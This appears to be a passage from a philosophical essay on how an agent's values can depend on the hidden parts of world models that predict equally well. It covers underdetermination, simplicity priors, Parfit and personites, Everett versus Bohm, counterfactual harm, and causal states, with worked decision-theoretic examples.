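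If two such universes also differ in who lives in the distant parts, that can affect what an agent should do nearby. Suppose the agent cares about average happiness and can see ten people, each at level 5. If those ten are everyone, adding a person at level 7 raises the average from 5 to 5.18. If there are also 90 unseen people at level 9, adding that person lowers the average from 8.60 to 8.58.

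### Lorentz's ether

Acuña and Dieks (2013), in *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice*, tested Laudan and Leplin's replies on a case from the history of physics. Hendrik Lorentz held that light travels through an ether, and that bodies shrink and clocks slow down when they move through it. Together, these effects make motion through the ether impossible to detect. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 makes the same predictions without assuming an absolute state of rest.

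Suppose two spaceships pass each other at 0.6 times the speed of light. Each crew measures the other's metre ruler as 80 centimetres long. In Einstein's theory, both measurements are right, because length is relative to a state of motion. In Lorentz's theory, if the first ship is at rest in the ether, only the second ship's ruler has really shrunk. The second crew gets 80 centimetres for the first ship's ruler because its own rulers have shrunk and its clocks are slow and out of step. If the second ship is at rest instead, the reverse is true, and no measurement can show which of these two descriptions is correct.

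Acuña and Dieks found evidence that favours Einstein's special relativity over Lorentz's theory, even though the two make the same predictions. As Alai reports, the slow turning of Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the Sun support general relativity, which supports special relativity, even though special relativity predicts neither effect. Physicists also abandoned Lorentz's theory of the electron around 1911 because it conflicted with quantum theory. Acuña and Dieks conclude that Laudan and Leplin showed only that scientists have tools with which they may eventually choose between such theories, and did not refute underdetermination.

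*Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier* (2026) gives a different account, in which every historical argument for Einstein's version over Lorentz's appealed to virtues such as economy and explanatory power, not to experiment. Both accounts can be right, because they concern different claims. Quantum theory counted against Lorentz's theory of the electron, but one can add an undetectable state of rest to almost any later theory. Lorentz believed in such a state until he died in 1928, and Frost-Arnold and Magnus note that Bohmian mechanics needs one.

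An agent that cares how long people live can use either theory if it counts the years they experience. Someone who travels at 0.6 times the speed of light relative to the Earth and ages 80 years has lived 100 years of ether time if the Earth is at rest in the ether, but 80 if the traveller is. An agent that valued ether time would have to guess which of them is at rest, and the evidence from Mercury would give it some reason to doubt that ether time exists.

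### Norton's dilemma

In a 2008 essay, Norton argued that examples of empirically equivalent theories undermine themselves. To prove in a few pages that two theories have the same observable consequences, a philosopher needs a compact description of those consequences. Normally the philosopher can get one only through the theories' unobserved parts, such as fields and forces, so the proof has to match these parts across the two theories. If they match completely, each theory converts into the other without loss, and the two are probably one theory in different forms. If one theory has something left over, the other makes the same predictions without it, so the extra part probably represents nothing real.

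Norton argues that in each of the well-known examples, we can't rule out that the two empirically equivalent theories are the same theory, so the examples are poor evidence that all theories have real rivals. He doesn't claim that empirically equivalent theories must be the same, since someone can always insist, as Lorentz did, that the extra part of one theory is real.

Norton's reasoning seems to apply to the sealed room, but it depends on an assumption that the room breaks. The models of the room can be proved equivalent in one line, because the food doesn't affect the clicks. Swapping two words turns the feeding model into the reversed one, and the person looks like surplus because "a click comes half the time" predicts just as well without one. But Norton assumed that nobody can summarise a theory's observable consequences without mentioning its unobserved parts, and he thought a theory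 that broke this rule would be a good candidate for trimming. The model of the room breaks it because nobody supposed there was a person inside in order to explain the clicks, and we have other reasons for believing in people and their hunger.

Norton's main examples of surplus also have a symmetry that the room lacks. Nothing favours one steady motion over another as Lorentz's state of rest, but there is plenty of evidence outside the room that food relieves hunger.

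Frost-Arnold and Magnus call the view that two apparent rivals are really one theory the "identical rivals" response. They compare it with three others.

| Response | What it involves | The agent outside the room |
|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | Suspend judgement | Still has to send the food or keep it |
| Fideist | Believe one theory on faith | Acts on whichever model it picked |
| Gnostic | Apply a further standard, such as simplicity | Has a reason to favour one model |
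| Identical rivals | Treat the theories as one | Ignores whether the person is fed |

Galileo was agnostic about a ship's motion. He thought there is a fact about whether the ship is moving, but that people below deck can't tell. In the electrodynamics of Einstein's day, a magnet moving past a wire at rest creates an electric field, which drives a current. If the wire moves instead, there is no such field, but an electromotive force drives the same current. In 1905 Einstein gave the "identical rivals" response, concluding that these are two descriptions of one situation.

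Frost-Arnold and Magnus argue that Einstein could do this only by denying that absolute motion exists, and that most real cases require a similar denial, which could turn out to be wrong. They imagine a theory that adds an undetectable dragon in a garage to ordinary particle physics. Treating the dragon as surplus is sensible, but it would prove mistaken if someone later built a "dragonometer" and detected it. Norton's argument therefore only identifies candidates for removal. Laudan and Leplin's argument about future instruments is too restrictive, because it would have ruled out Einstein's decision to drop absolute motion.

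They think no rule can settle such cases, but suggest asking whether anyone is likely to detect the difference in future, and whether the disputed thing helps scientists develop the theory. Physicists had good reason to expect that they would one day detect neutrinos, whereas no improvement to existing instruments would bring anyone closer to measuring absolute velocity. Hunger is more like the neutrino, because people detect it every day and only a wall stops them from detecting it in the sealed room. This is a strong reason not to treat the feeding and reversed models as the same.

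*Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory* (2016) replies to Norton with pairs of theories whose predictions differ very slightly. For example, particles of light have no mass in one theory and a tiny mass in another. The theories are distinct because their predictions differ, but if the mass is small enough, we have no realistic prospect of telling them apart.

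We can change the room in the same way. Suppose the chance of a click is exactly 0.5 in the feeding model and 0.500001 in the reversed one. Shifting the odds between them by a factor of eight would take about a trillion steps on average, or 33,000 years at one step per second. Nobody would call these models the same theory. It would be strange if removing that one-in-a-million difference made whether a person is hungry a matter of wording.

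### Weighing the two models of the room

If the models are rivals and can have unequal support, the agent should weigh them instead of merging them. It can set the weights with a simplicity prior, which halves a model's probability for every extra bit needed to write the model down. Suppose the agent considers only the feeding and reversed models, and the reversed one takes 3 more bits because it has to describe an exception to the usual effects of food. The odds are then 8 to 1 in favour of the feeding model.

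| Action | Utility if the feeding model is true (probability 8/9) | Utility if the reversed model is true (probability 1/9) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send food | 1 | 0 | 8/9 |
| Keep food | 0 | 1 | 1/9 |

The agent should send the food. If the prior is wrong, the clicks will never reveal it.

An agent that weighs the models may choose differently from one that just believes the likelier model. Suppose that in the reversed model, sending food kills the person, which has a utility of −10. Sending food is then worth 8/9 − 10/9, or −2/9, while keeping it is still worth 1/9. The agent should keep the food even though it thinks food would probably help.

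An agent that keeps both models can also use new instruments. Suppose it gets a microphone that correctly identifies whether the person is fed or hungry nine times out of ten. The agent sends food, and the microphone indicates hunger. That reading is nine times as likely under the reversed model as under the feeding model, so odds of 8 to 1 in favor of the feeding model become 9 to 8 against it. With the original utilities, the agent should now keep the food.

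The true model may be one the agent has never thought of. Stanford argues that this has been the normal situation in science. When Aristotle's mechanics gave way to Descartes's, and Descartes's to Newton's, the evidence available earlier already supported the later theory, but nobody had conceived of it. The agent could reserve some probability for unknown models. Even if sending food did harm in all of them, with the same utilities as in the reversed model, the agent should still send food unless it assigned them more than 7/16 of the total probability.

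### Simplicity, truth and language

The 3 bits depend on the language in which the agent writes its models. Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem in the 1950s with the word "grue", which applies to things observed before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald seen before that date fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) gives a more extreme version. For any theory, we can define a quantity Ξ that is zero exactly when all the theory's laws hold, for instance by squaring the amount by which each law fails and adding up the results. The whole theory then reads "Ξ = 0", and no theory could be shorter.

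A made-up word has the same effect in the sealed room. Suppose "sed" means "fed" when applied to people outside the room and "hungry" when applied to the person inside. In English, the feeding model is "food makes people fed", and the reversed model needs an exception for the room. In a language that replaces "fed" with "sed", the reversed model is "food makes people sed", and the feeding model needs the exception. If the exception takes 3 bits to state in either language, switching from English to the new language changes the odds on the feeding model from 8 to 1 in favor to 8 to 1 against, and the agent keeps the food.

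Changing the language can lengthen a description by at most the length of the instructions for translating between the languages. If one theory is a million bits shorter than another, it stays shorter in any language that needs only short translation instructions. A change of language could still reverse a difference of 3 bits.

Scorzato's solution requires each formulation of a theory to list basic quantities that people can measure directly, with each result given as a central value and an unbroken margin of error. The theory's complexity is the length of its shortest formulation that meets this requirement. "Ξ = 0" does not qualify, because people generally can't measure Ξ this way. Nor can they measure "grue" this way around the date when its meaning switches. But in the sealed room, the requirement gives no obvious reason to prefer "fed" to "sed", because the two words apply to exactly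 the same people wherever anyone can take measurements.

Scorzato also doesn't claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true. He aims to describe how scientists choose theories. He thinks that asking for a guarantee of future success revives David Hume's problem of justifying induction, which he doesn't expect anyone to solve. But an agent that wants the person to be fed needs more than a description of how scientists choose.

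Alai thinks that simplicity is evidence of truth, as are explanatory power, fit with other accepted theories, and similar virtues. Scientists rely on these virtues, and he argues that their success at predicting and explaining shows that they are largely right to do so. But the feeding and reversed models never differ in their predictions, so a record of successful predictions doesn't show that the simpler one is true. Better evidence would come from theories that once made the same predictions and later made different ones. Alai mentions that astronomers accepted Copernicus's system long before space travel provided evidence against its rivals. By his account, though, they accepted it because it was the only one compatible with Newton's dynamics, so the case is better evidence that fit with other theories indicates truth than that simplicity does.

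Norton thinks appeals to simplicity are a rough way of using facts about the case at hand. In the sealed room, the relevant fact is how often people build devices that take other people's meals. An agent that knows this can set its odds without counting bits in any language, provided its own hatch is like the rest. If inspectors had found the device behind one hatch in nine, the odds would again be 8 to 1 for the feeding model. Such devices are surely much rarer, which gives the agent a stronger reason to send the food than the 3 bits did.

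## Disputes over persons, quantum worlds and harm, 1984 to 2026

In disputes in philosophy, physics and medicine, as in the artificial case of the sealed room, rival accounts make the same predictions, but people who accept different accounts draw different conclusions about what is good. This section covers disputes over whether a person survives an operation, whether every outcome of a quantum experiment happens to somebody, and whether a treatment harms patients.

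### Parfit's empty questions

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that some questions about survival have no answer and do not need one. In his best-known example, a machine scans a traveller's body on Earth, destroys it and builds an exact copy on Mars. Some people think the traveller arrives on Mars, and others think the traveller dies and is replaced by a replica. Asking the person on Mars does not settle which view is right, because a replica would also remember the traveller's life and feel sure of being the traveller.

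In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit imagines operations in which surgeons replace different proportions of his cells with exact duplicates. He survives if they replace none. If replacing them all would produce somebody else, and survival is all or nothing, there must be a sharp borderline somewhere in between. Nobody could find it, because whoever wakes up will believe he is Parfit. Models that put the borderline at 30% and at 70% therefore predict the same observations.

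Parfit thought these models would be real rivals if each person had a soul that either stays with the body or leaves it. He believed souls might have existed, but that the evidence is against them. Without souls, he held, a person's existence just consists in a body and a connected series of experiences. Anyone who knows which cells the surgeons replaced, and how the patient's memories and intentions continue, knows everything that happens. "Would that person be me?" is then an empty question, because "yes" and "no" are only two descriptions of the same course of events. Parfit compared it to asking whether an audio system is still the same one after half its components are replaced.

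Suppose Parfit is paralysed and surgeons can graft his head onto the healthy body of his identical twin, whose brain is dying. Staying paralysed has a utility of 6, waking up in a healthy body 10, and ceasing to exist 0. A patient who thinks there is a probability *d* that his soul won't follow his head values the operation at 10(1 − *d*), so he should refuse it if *d* is more than 0.4. Nothing the person says after the operation will help anyone estimate *d*. On Parfit's view, the operation is worth 10 whether or not we call the resulting person Parfit.

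Parfit's reason is that if one fact just consists in certain others, only those others can matter in themselves. Johnston, one of his critics, calls this an "argument from below". Getting a new body below the neck would not matter much in itself, and on the view that Parfit would not survive this, his not surviving consists only in getting that body. He concludes that "what matters is reality, not how it is described".

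Mark Johnston reasoned in the opposite direction. He held that because survival matters, whatever it consists in matters too, even if it looks trivial when considered alone. He added that if everything consists in the movements of particles, and no such movement matters in itself, Parfit's argument would imply that nothing matters. Parfit answered that he meant a closer relation than the one between particles and persons. He said that someone who understood the word "person" and knew all about a patient's bodily and mental continuity could work out who had survived, but that nobody could work out the facts about a person from the movements of particles and a knowledge of English.

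In *Johnston versus Johnston*, Kowalczyk (2022) doubts that the rule connecting continuity with persons is only a rule of language, because the facts about continuity are compatible with there being no lasting persons, and words cannot bring people into existence. If Kowalczyk is right, two models could match on every cell and every memory and still differ on who survives.

Parfit thought that some questions nobody can answer are not empty. He imagined scientists who know everything about the behaviour and nerves of an insect or an alien that wriggles after an injury, but who still ask whether it is in great pain or is "merely like an insentient machine". He found it incredible that these could be two descriptions of the same state of affairs.

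### Personites

In 2016 Johnston described a problem in which the number of things that exist seems to change what people owe one another. It starts from "worm theory", in which a person extends through time much as a road extends through space, and is made up of stages as a road is made up of stretches. If every unbroken run of stages is also a thing, each life contains a huge number of shorter person-like things, which Johnston called personites. One of yours began at your birth and will end tonight. A theory with whole persons but no personites makes the same predictions, because it can include all the same stages and experiences.

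Noonan (2022), in *The Personite Problem and the Stage-Theoretic Reply*, sets out Johnston's argument in steps:

1. Every possible person has moral status, which means that their interests count.
2. If two things have exactly the same intrinsic nature and one has moral status, so does the other.
3. Every personite has the same intrinsic nature as some possible person, namely one who lives for only that long.
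4. Therefore, every personite has moral status.

In Johnston's main example, Mark plans to spend three months in Budapest and first takes an unpleasant month-long course in Hungarian. The course is worth it for Mark, but his personites that end before the trip get only the course. It would be wrong to make strangers study for a month so that Mark could enjoy his holiday, and by taking the course he seems to treat these personites the same way. Punishment raises a similar problem because it also falls on personites that did not exist when the crime took place.

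Adding up welfare over all these beings gives strange results. An 80-year life divided into yearly stages contains 3,240 unbroken runs of stages, including the whole life. The first year belongs to 80 of them and the fortieth to 1,640. A utility function that counts each being's pain separately would make a headache at 39 about twenty times as bad as the same headache in the first year. An agent that adopted worm theory and kept the rule "add up everyone's welfare" would therefore change its behaviour without having learned anything about what people feel.

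In *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, Kaiserman tries to avoid the conclusion by changing what "person" refers to. Stage theory and worm theory have the same stages, but in stage theory a person is a single momentary stage. "I will be in Hungary" is true if a suitably related later stage is in Hungary. No personite that lasts a month could be just like a momentary person, so step 3 fails.

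Noonan replies that the problem can be restated for stage theory. Suppose a child learns Hungarian, then has a brain transplant and moves to Hungary in a new body. In stage theory, the child and the human animal in the classroom are the same momentary thing. But "this animal will benefit later" is false, because the animal's body does not survive the transplant. To avoid concluding that the lessons wrong the animal, a stage theorist has to say that the reference of "has moral status" can change depending on whether we call the thing a child or an animal. Worm theorists can say that too, and could then reject step 2 without changing what "person" means.

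Kowalczyk objects to step 2 with an argument about cats. All of a cat except its tail is just like a possible tailless cat. If being a cat depended only on a thing's intrinsic nature, in the sense that step 2 requires, that part would be a second cat inside the first, and the part that lacked only a whisker would be a third. Most people reject that conclusion without denying that cats have parts. They can likewise deny that something just like a person is a further being with moral status if it is part of a longer-lived person.

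Kowalczyk thinks ordinary ethics can survive even if personites have moral status. The usual principle is that a later benefit makes up for an earlier burden only if both come to the same person. We can instead say that the benefit makes up for the burden if the stages that receive them are psychologically continuous. Mark in Budapest is continuous with Mark in the classroom, so the holiday makes up for the course, however many personites end in between. *Worm-theoretic Persistence and Temporal Predication* accepts that a life contains more than one being with moral status, and also argues that ordinary ethical thinking can accommodate this.

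In another response, *Johnston’s Puzzle about Personites* suggests that even if an oracle told us worm theory was true, we would still think that Mark may take the course and that it would be wrong for a neighbour to enrol him without his consent. This is some evidence that people's values never depended on how many things there are in a life. But Noonan (2025), in *The personite problem remains*, still thinks we must give up either the theory that includes personites or central parts of ordinary morality.

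### Everyone who wins and everyone who loses

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of states that correspond to different measurement results. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that the world branches when a measurement is made, and that each result happens in some branch, to some successor of the person who made the measurement. Each branch has a weight equal to the textbook probability of its result. In Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm published in 1952, a wave guides particles that always have exact positions. The wave branches as it does in Everett's theory, but the particles follow only one branch and leave the others empty. Physicists generally think the two theories make the same predictions.

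Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, argues that how good and bad results are spread across branches is something new for a believer in Everett's theory to care about. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain 45 units of utility and a quantum gamble that gives 0 or 100 with equal weight. If only one result happens, the gamble has an expected utility of 50, so the agent should take it. In Everett's theory, the gamble leaves one successor with 0 and another with 100. An agent that cares about fairness between its successors may prefer to give each of them 45.

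Price supports this with a story about a swimmer who loses a leg to a shark. A clinic offers to copy the remaining leg and attach the copy, with a small risk that the patient will end up with none. Accepting seems reasonable. Then the patient learns that the surgeons will copy the whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up in another ward with no legs. Price is much less happy with this, and would feel no better if the other ward were in a very low-weight branch.

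Price says that in an ordinary gamble we give little thought to an unlikely victim because we are confident there will be none. Under Everett's theory we lose this excuse, because a victim in a low-weight branch exists and the suffering is "real pain, despite its weight". Hilary Greaves answered that dividing goods between one's own successors differs from dividing them between other people, because all the successors are oneself. Price replied that decision theory takes account of whatever an agent cares about when choosing, whether or not the beneficiaries are later versions of the agent.

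In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, Wallace (2009) set out to prove that a rational agent in Everett's theory must act as if weights were probabilities. In the simplest case, two results have equal weight, and one bet pays a prize on the first result while another pays the same prize on the second. After each bet, the agent's successors can erase the record of which result occurred and keep only the prize or the lack of one. Both bets then lead to the same physical state, so the agent should value them equally. Wallace handles unequal weights by splitting branches further, so that a branch with weight 2/3 becomes two with weight 1/3 each. The agent is not supposed to care about the extra split. With some further assumptions, this implies that the agent must maximise the weighted average of some utility function.

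That conclusion still lets the agent refuse the gamble. Wallace points out that an agent with Price's concerns can give bad results a lower utility and good results less extra utility. If the agent keeps 0 and 100 but raises the certain option from 45 to 60, that option has a higher utility than the gamble, which is worth 50. Wallace says the theory allows people to change their utility function when they come to believe in many worlds, but he doesn't want to change his own and adds, "Call me callous". His reply defends the mathematics but accepts that two people who start with the same values could reasonably act differently because one believes Everett and the other believes Bohm.

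Wallace rules out some of the preferences Price had in mind. For example, an agent might refuse any act that leaves a successor in agony in some branch, however low that branch's weight. This violates Wallace's continuity assumption, under which a small enough change to two acts never reverses a preference between them. Such an agent might also have to refuse almost every act, since nearly anything it does will go terribly wrong in some branch.

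Other rules violate Wallace's assumption of diachronic consistency, which excludes conflicts between an agent and its successors. Suppose an agent scores each option by its weighted average over branches minus a quarter of the gap between the best and worst branches. The certain option scores 45 and the gamble scores 50 − 25, or 25, so it takes the certain option. Now suppose the world first splits into three branches of equal weight. One successor gets 0, another gets 100, and the third can choose between 45 and the gamble. Before the split, the agent wants the third successor to gamble, because the overall gap will be 100 either way and gambling raises the average from 48.3 to 50. But if that successor considers only its own future branches, it will take the 45.

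Wallace thinks nobody could act if such conflicts were normal, because branching never stops. But the conflict disappears if the successor keeps counting the other two branches, since it will then gamble too. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) objects that Wallace never justifies assuming that preferences in one branch cannot depend on what the agent knows about other branches. *One world versus many* (2009) doubts the approach more generally, because Wallace adapted it from L. J. Savage's theory of rational choice in a single uncertain world. If Savage's axioms are not wholly satisfactory there, the paper argues, extending them to many worlds is unlikely to produce a complete account of rationality.

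### Are there people in Bohm's empty branches?

Whether Bohm's theory differs from Everett's in this respect depends on what the empty branches contain. Everettians such as David Deutsch and Wallace think these branches contain people. Wallace describes Everett's theory as ordinary quantum mechanics taken literally, in which worlds are patterns that emerge in the quantum state. The wave in Bohm's theory obeys the same equation and has the same patterns. If the right kind of pattern is enough to make a person, Bohm's theory has as many people as Everett's, and the particles only mark one branch.

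Defenders of Bohm's theory reply that people consist of particles, and that the wave only determines how those particles move. On this view, a pattern in an empty branch behaves like a person without being one, much like James's automatic sweetheart. Whether such patterns are people determines what an agent that subtracts a quarter of the gap should do with the original gamble.

| Theory | Who lives with the result | Value of the gamble | Choice |
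|---|---|---|---|
| Everett | One successor with 0, one with 100 | 25 | 45 for certain |
| Bohm, with nobody in the empty branches | One person, with 0 or 100 | 50 | gamble |
| Bohm, with people in the empty branches | One successor with 0, one with 100 | 25 | 45 for certain |

If the agent assigns probability *e* to both branches containing people, the gamble is worth 50 − 25*e*. The agent should take the certain option if *e* is more than 0.2.

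Some physicists have proposed mixtures of the two theories. *Multiplicity in Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2015) describes Deutsch's 1985 version, which has infinitely many worlds at all times, and several later proposals for many worlds based on Bohm's theory. In Deutsch's version, a measurement divides the existing worlds into groups whose sizes match the probabilities. This would answer Price's question about why weight matters, because a branch with a weight of one in a thousand would contain one-thousandth of the worlds and a correspondingly small share of the people who suffer or benefit.

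### Harm that no experiment can measure

Suppose a disease has a 50% survival rate with or without treatment. Each patient has one of two hidden types, which are equally common. In one model, the treatment does nothing, so one type always survives and the other always dies. In another, one type survives only if treated and the other only if untreated.

| Model | Type A | Type B | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated | Share harmed by treatment |
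|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | lives either way | dies either way | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reversal | lives only if untreated | lives only if treated | 50% | 50% | 1/2 |

As with the two models of Alice and her doses, no trial can tell these apart unless doctors know the patients' types.

Judea Pearl's method for working out what would have happened to a particular patient uses a structural causal model, in which each outcome follows from its causes and a hidden noise variable. One infers the hidden variable from what happened, changes the action, and works out the new outcome with the hidden variable held fixed. If a treated patient dies, then in the no-effect model the patient must be type B and would have died anyway, while in the reversal model the patient must be type A and would have lived without treatment.

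*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses Pearl's method to define harm. The harm to a person is how much better off they would have been under a default action, such as no treatment, or zero if they would not have been better off. Averaging over patients gives the expected harm. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, this is the probability that a patient dies when treated but would have survived untreated.

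In an example from Richens and colleagues, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing to the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both lead to 80% recovery, but the first harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered untreated. They say that doctors systematically prefer the first treatment. They prove that an action's benefit minus its harm always equals its expected utility minus that of the default action, so an agent that maximises expected utility will accept any extra harm in exchange for equal extra benefit. To make an agent averse to harm, they subtract the harm, multiplied by a number λ, from its utility.

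If λ is 1, treatment in the no-effect model is worth 0.5, the same as no treatment. In the reversal model, treatment is worth 0.5 − 0.5, or 0, so the agent should not treat anyone.

Trial results can set limits on the share of patients a treatment harms. If treatment raises survival from 50% to 60%, that share could be anything from 0 to 40%, because only 40% die when treated. With λ equal to 1, an agent should treat patients only if the share is below 10%. If it is 20%, the agent withholds the treatment, even though every patient who wants to live and knows only the survival rates would ask for it.

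How much harm an act does depends on the choice of default as well as on the model and the utility function. In the reversal model, withholding treatment harms half of all patients if treatment is the default. Richens and colleagues recommend choosing a default that suits the purpose, such as a placebo or standard medical practice. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) proposes a rival definition, under which an act harms someone only if it causes an outcome below a default level of utility. If that level is survival, treatment still harms half of all patients in the reversal model. If it is death, because nobody expected these patients to live, treatment harms no one in either model.

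Later work has tried to learn about harm from data by adding assumptions. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers systems that help a human expert make predictions. Such a system does harm if the expert gets a case wrong with its help but would have got it right alone. The average harm can be estimated or bounded from ordinary data only under certain assumptions. In the medical example, assuming that treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived would rule out the reversal model, even though that model would still fit the data equally well.

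### What a conventionalist can dissolve

A conventionalist has a good case for treating the dispute about personites, the shorter stretches of a person's life, as a choice of language. People who count only whole persons and people who also count personites can agree about every stage and every experience. In *The existence of personites*, Eklund (2019) argues that denying that personites exist therefore cannot alone solve Johnston's problem, since they may exist according to some possible concepts of existence and not others. Showing that one concept is better for metaphysics would not help either, because the things most useful in explanations need not be the ones that matter morally.

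The agent can instead require its utility function to give the same answer in both languages, as it did with the dictionaries for the heated disc. Adding up welfare over beings fails this test, but Kowalczyk's principle about psychologically continuous stages passes. Adding up experiences also passes if a person and a personite share a single pain, though Eklund warns that this assumption needs an argument. The agent can treat Parfit's questions about survival the same way if there are no souls. An agent that gives souls some probability still has a factual question to weigh, like the patient considering the head graft.

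The difference between Everett and Bohm is much harder to explain away. One could try to translate Everett's branches into Bohm's occupied and empty ones, but the translation preserves what an agent cares about only if the empty branches contain people. The question of whether a pattern in a wave feels pain resembles Parfit's question about the wriggling creature, and deciding how to use the word "person" would not answer it.

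With harm, the answer depends on what the hidden types are. Suppose a random event in the patient's body, such as a radioactive decay, determines whether the patient lives, and it happens only after the doctor has acted. There may be no fact about how that event would have gone if the doctor had acted differently. A modeller could make the event's outcomes under the two actions always match, always differ or be independent, which would put the share of patients harmed at 0, 1/2 or 1/4. Nothing in the patient corresponds to this choice, so a conventionalist can reasonably say the choice is only a matter of description.

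But if the type is a gene that nobody has found yet, the models describe different patients. A test for the gene would let doctors save everyone in the reversal model by treating only type B, but half of the patients in the no-effect model would still die.

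## Reducing a model to what it predicts, 1989 to 2026

An agent could try to avoid disputes about hidden things by reducing its model to what it predicts and attaching its values to what remains. The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young showed how to reduce a model this way in 1989, while looking for a way to measure how much structure a stream of data contains. In *Computational Mechanics* (1999), Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the method gives the smallest summary of the past that loses no predictive power.

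### Causal states

Suppose a source emits 0s and 1s, and its 1s always come in runs of even length. After an even number of 1s it emits 0 or 1 with equal chance, and after an odd number it always emits another 1. Someone predicting this source needs to remember only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd, so all possible pasts fall into two groups.

For any source, Crutchfield and Young's method puts two pasts in the same group if every possible future, however long, has the same probability after one as after the other. Shalizi and Crutchfield call the groups causal states, though they mean "causal" only in the weak sense that one kind of event regularly follows another. A causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state, so these states and the probabilities of moving between them form a complete model, which is the minimal predictive model.

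Shalizi and Crutchfield compared causal states with every other way of sorting pasts into groups. They proved that someone who knows only the current causal state can predict the future as well as someone who remembers the entire past. They measured the memory a grouping needs by its entropy, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify the current group. Among all groupings that predict this well, causal states need the least memory. Any grouping that matches them in both prediction and memory is identical to them, except perhaps for pasts that have zero probability.

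In the proof, a group that contains pasts from two causal states blends two different forecasts, so it predicts less well than the two states would separately. A rival grouping that predicts perfectly can therefore only split causal states into smaller groups, which takes at least as much memory. The theorems assume that the exact probabilities are known and do not change over time, and that the source's past is the only evidence about its future.

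Causal states are attractive things for an agent to value because they are unique. Two agents may have learned different hidden states, but if they agree on all predictions, they arrive at the same causal states. No two causal states have the same forecast, so there is only one way to match one agent's states to the other's. An agent that valued only causal states would never have to choose between dictionaries, as with "fed" and "hungry". Shalizi and Crutchfield write that Occam's razor "all but forces us to use them", and *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) presents causal states as the architecture of a complex system. If that is right, an agent that keeps only causal states loses no real part of the system.

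### A source with two hidden states

*Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) describes a source of 0s and 1s that casts doubt on the idea that world models with the same predictions are interchangeable for an agent's values. The source has two hidden states, A and B. In A it always emits 1, then stays or moves to B with equal probability. In B it either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and moves to A, again with equal probability.

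An observer who has just seen a 0 knows that the source is in A. If the next *n* symbols are all 1s, the source either stayed in A throughout or moved to B after one of those symbols and remained there. Each of these *n* + 1 histories involves *n* choices between two equally likely options, so they are equally probable. All but one end in B, so the probability of B is *n*/(*n* + 1). The source emits 0 half the time when it is in B, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is *n*/(2(*n* + 1)).

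| Ones since the last 0 | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of a 0 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 9/20 |

Every value of *n* gives a different forecast, so the minimal predictive model has infinitely many states. It needs about 2.71 bits of memory, according to *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014). The source spends half its time in A and half in B, so its hidden state is only 1 bit.

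This is consistent with the theorem about smallest summaries, which compares only ways of sorting pasts. Sorting pasts cannot reveal whether the source is in A or B, because a past ending in 0 then 1 fits both equally well. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) makes the general point that in such cases an observer can predict only from probabilities over the hidden states. The smallest model for prediction is therefore not always the simplest description of a world. Here that model has infinitely many states, and most people would rather describe the source as having two.

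But an agent that attached its values to the simplest hidden model would no longer have a unique model. Travers and Crutchfield note that infinitely many hidden models generate any process of this kind. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (2011) reports that nobody had found a standard way to choose one, although some are much smaller than the minimal predictive model. In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (2017), Ruebeck, James and colleagues found the smallest hidden model that generates sequences of 0s and 1s in which only the latest symbol affects the next. Even for these simple sequences, the model takes one of three forms, depending on the probabilities. A small correction to an estimated probability could therefore replace the hidden states an agent cares about with different ones. Natural latents, hidden variables that satisfy some extra conditions,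 are one attempt to recover uniqueness.

### Valuing state A

Suppose an agent gives utility 1 to state A and 0 to state B. After *n* ones, its expected utility is 1/(*n* + 1), which depends only on the causal state. The agent can store that number with each causal state and then forget A and B. It can also restate its goal as a prediction, because 1/(*n* + 1) equals 1 minus twice the probability that the next symbol is 0.

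The agent needs the two-state model to find this formula. Someone with only the causal states would have a list of forecasts, and nothing in it would identify 1/(*n* + 1) as the quantity to maximise.

In the sealed room, merging pasts loses even the expected value. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* extends causal states to systems that respond to inputs, such as an agent's actions. A past then includes both inputs and outputs, and two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for future outputs, whatever inputs come next. The clicks don't depend on the agent's actions, so all pasts in the room form a single causal state. Merging them erases whether the agent has just sent food or kept it, so no single expected value assigned to that state can be right for both cases.

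### How much memory values need

An agent can use the minimal predictive model of the two-state source with finite memory by merging causal states with nearly equal forecasts. From *n* = 24 onwards, the probability that a 0 comes next always lies between 0.48 and 0.5. An agent that treats all these cases alike and predicts 0.49 is off by at most 0.01, and its estimate of the value is off by at most 0.02. No similar approximation works in the sealed room, where merging pasts does not reduce predictive accuracy but can change the value from 0 to 1.

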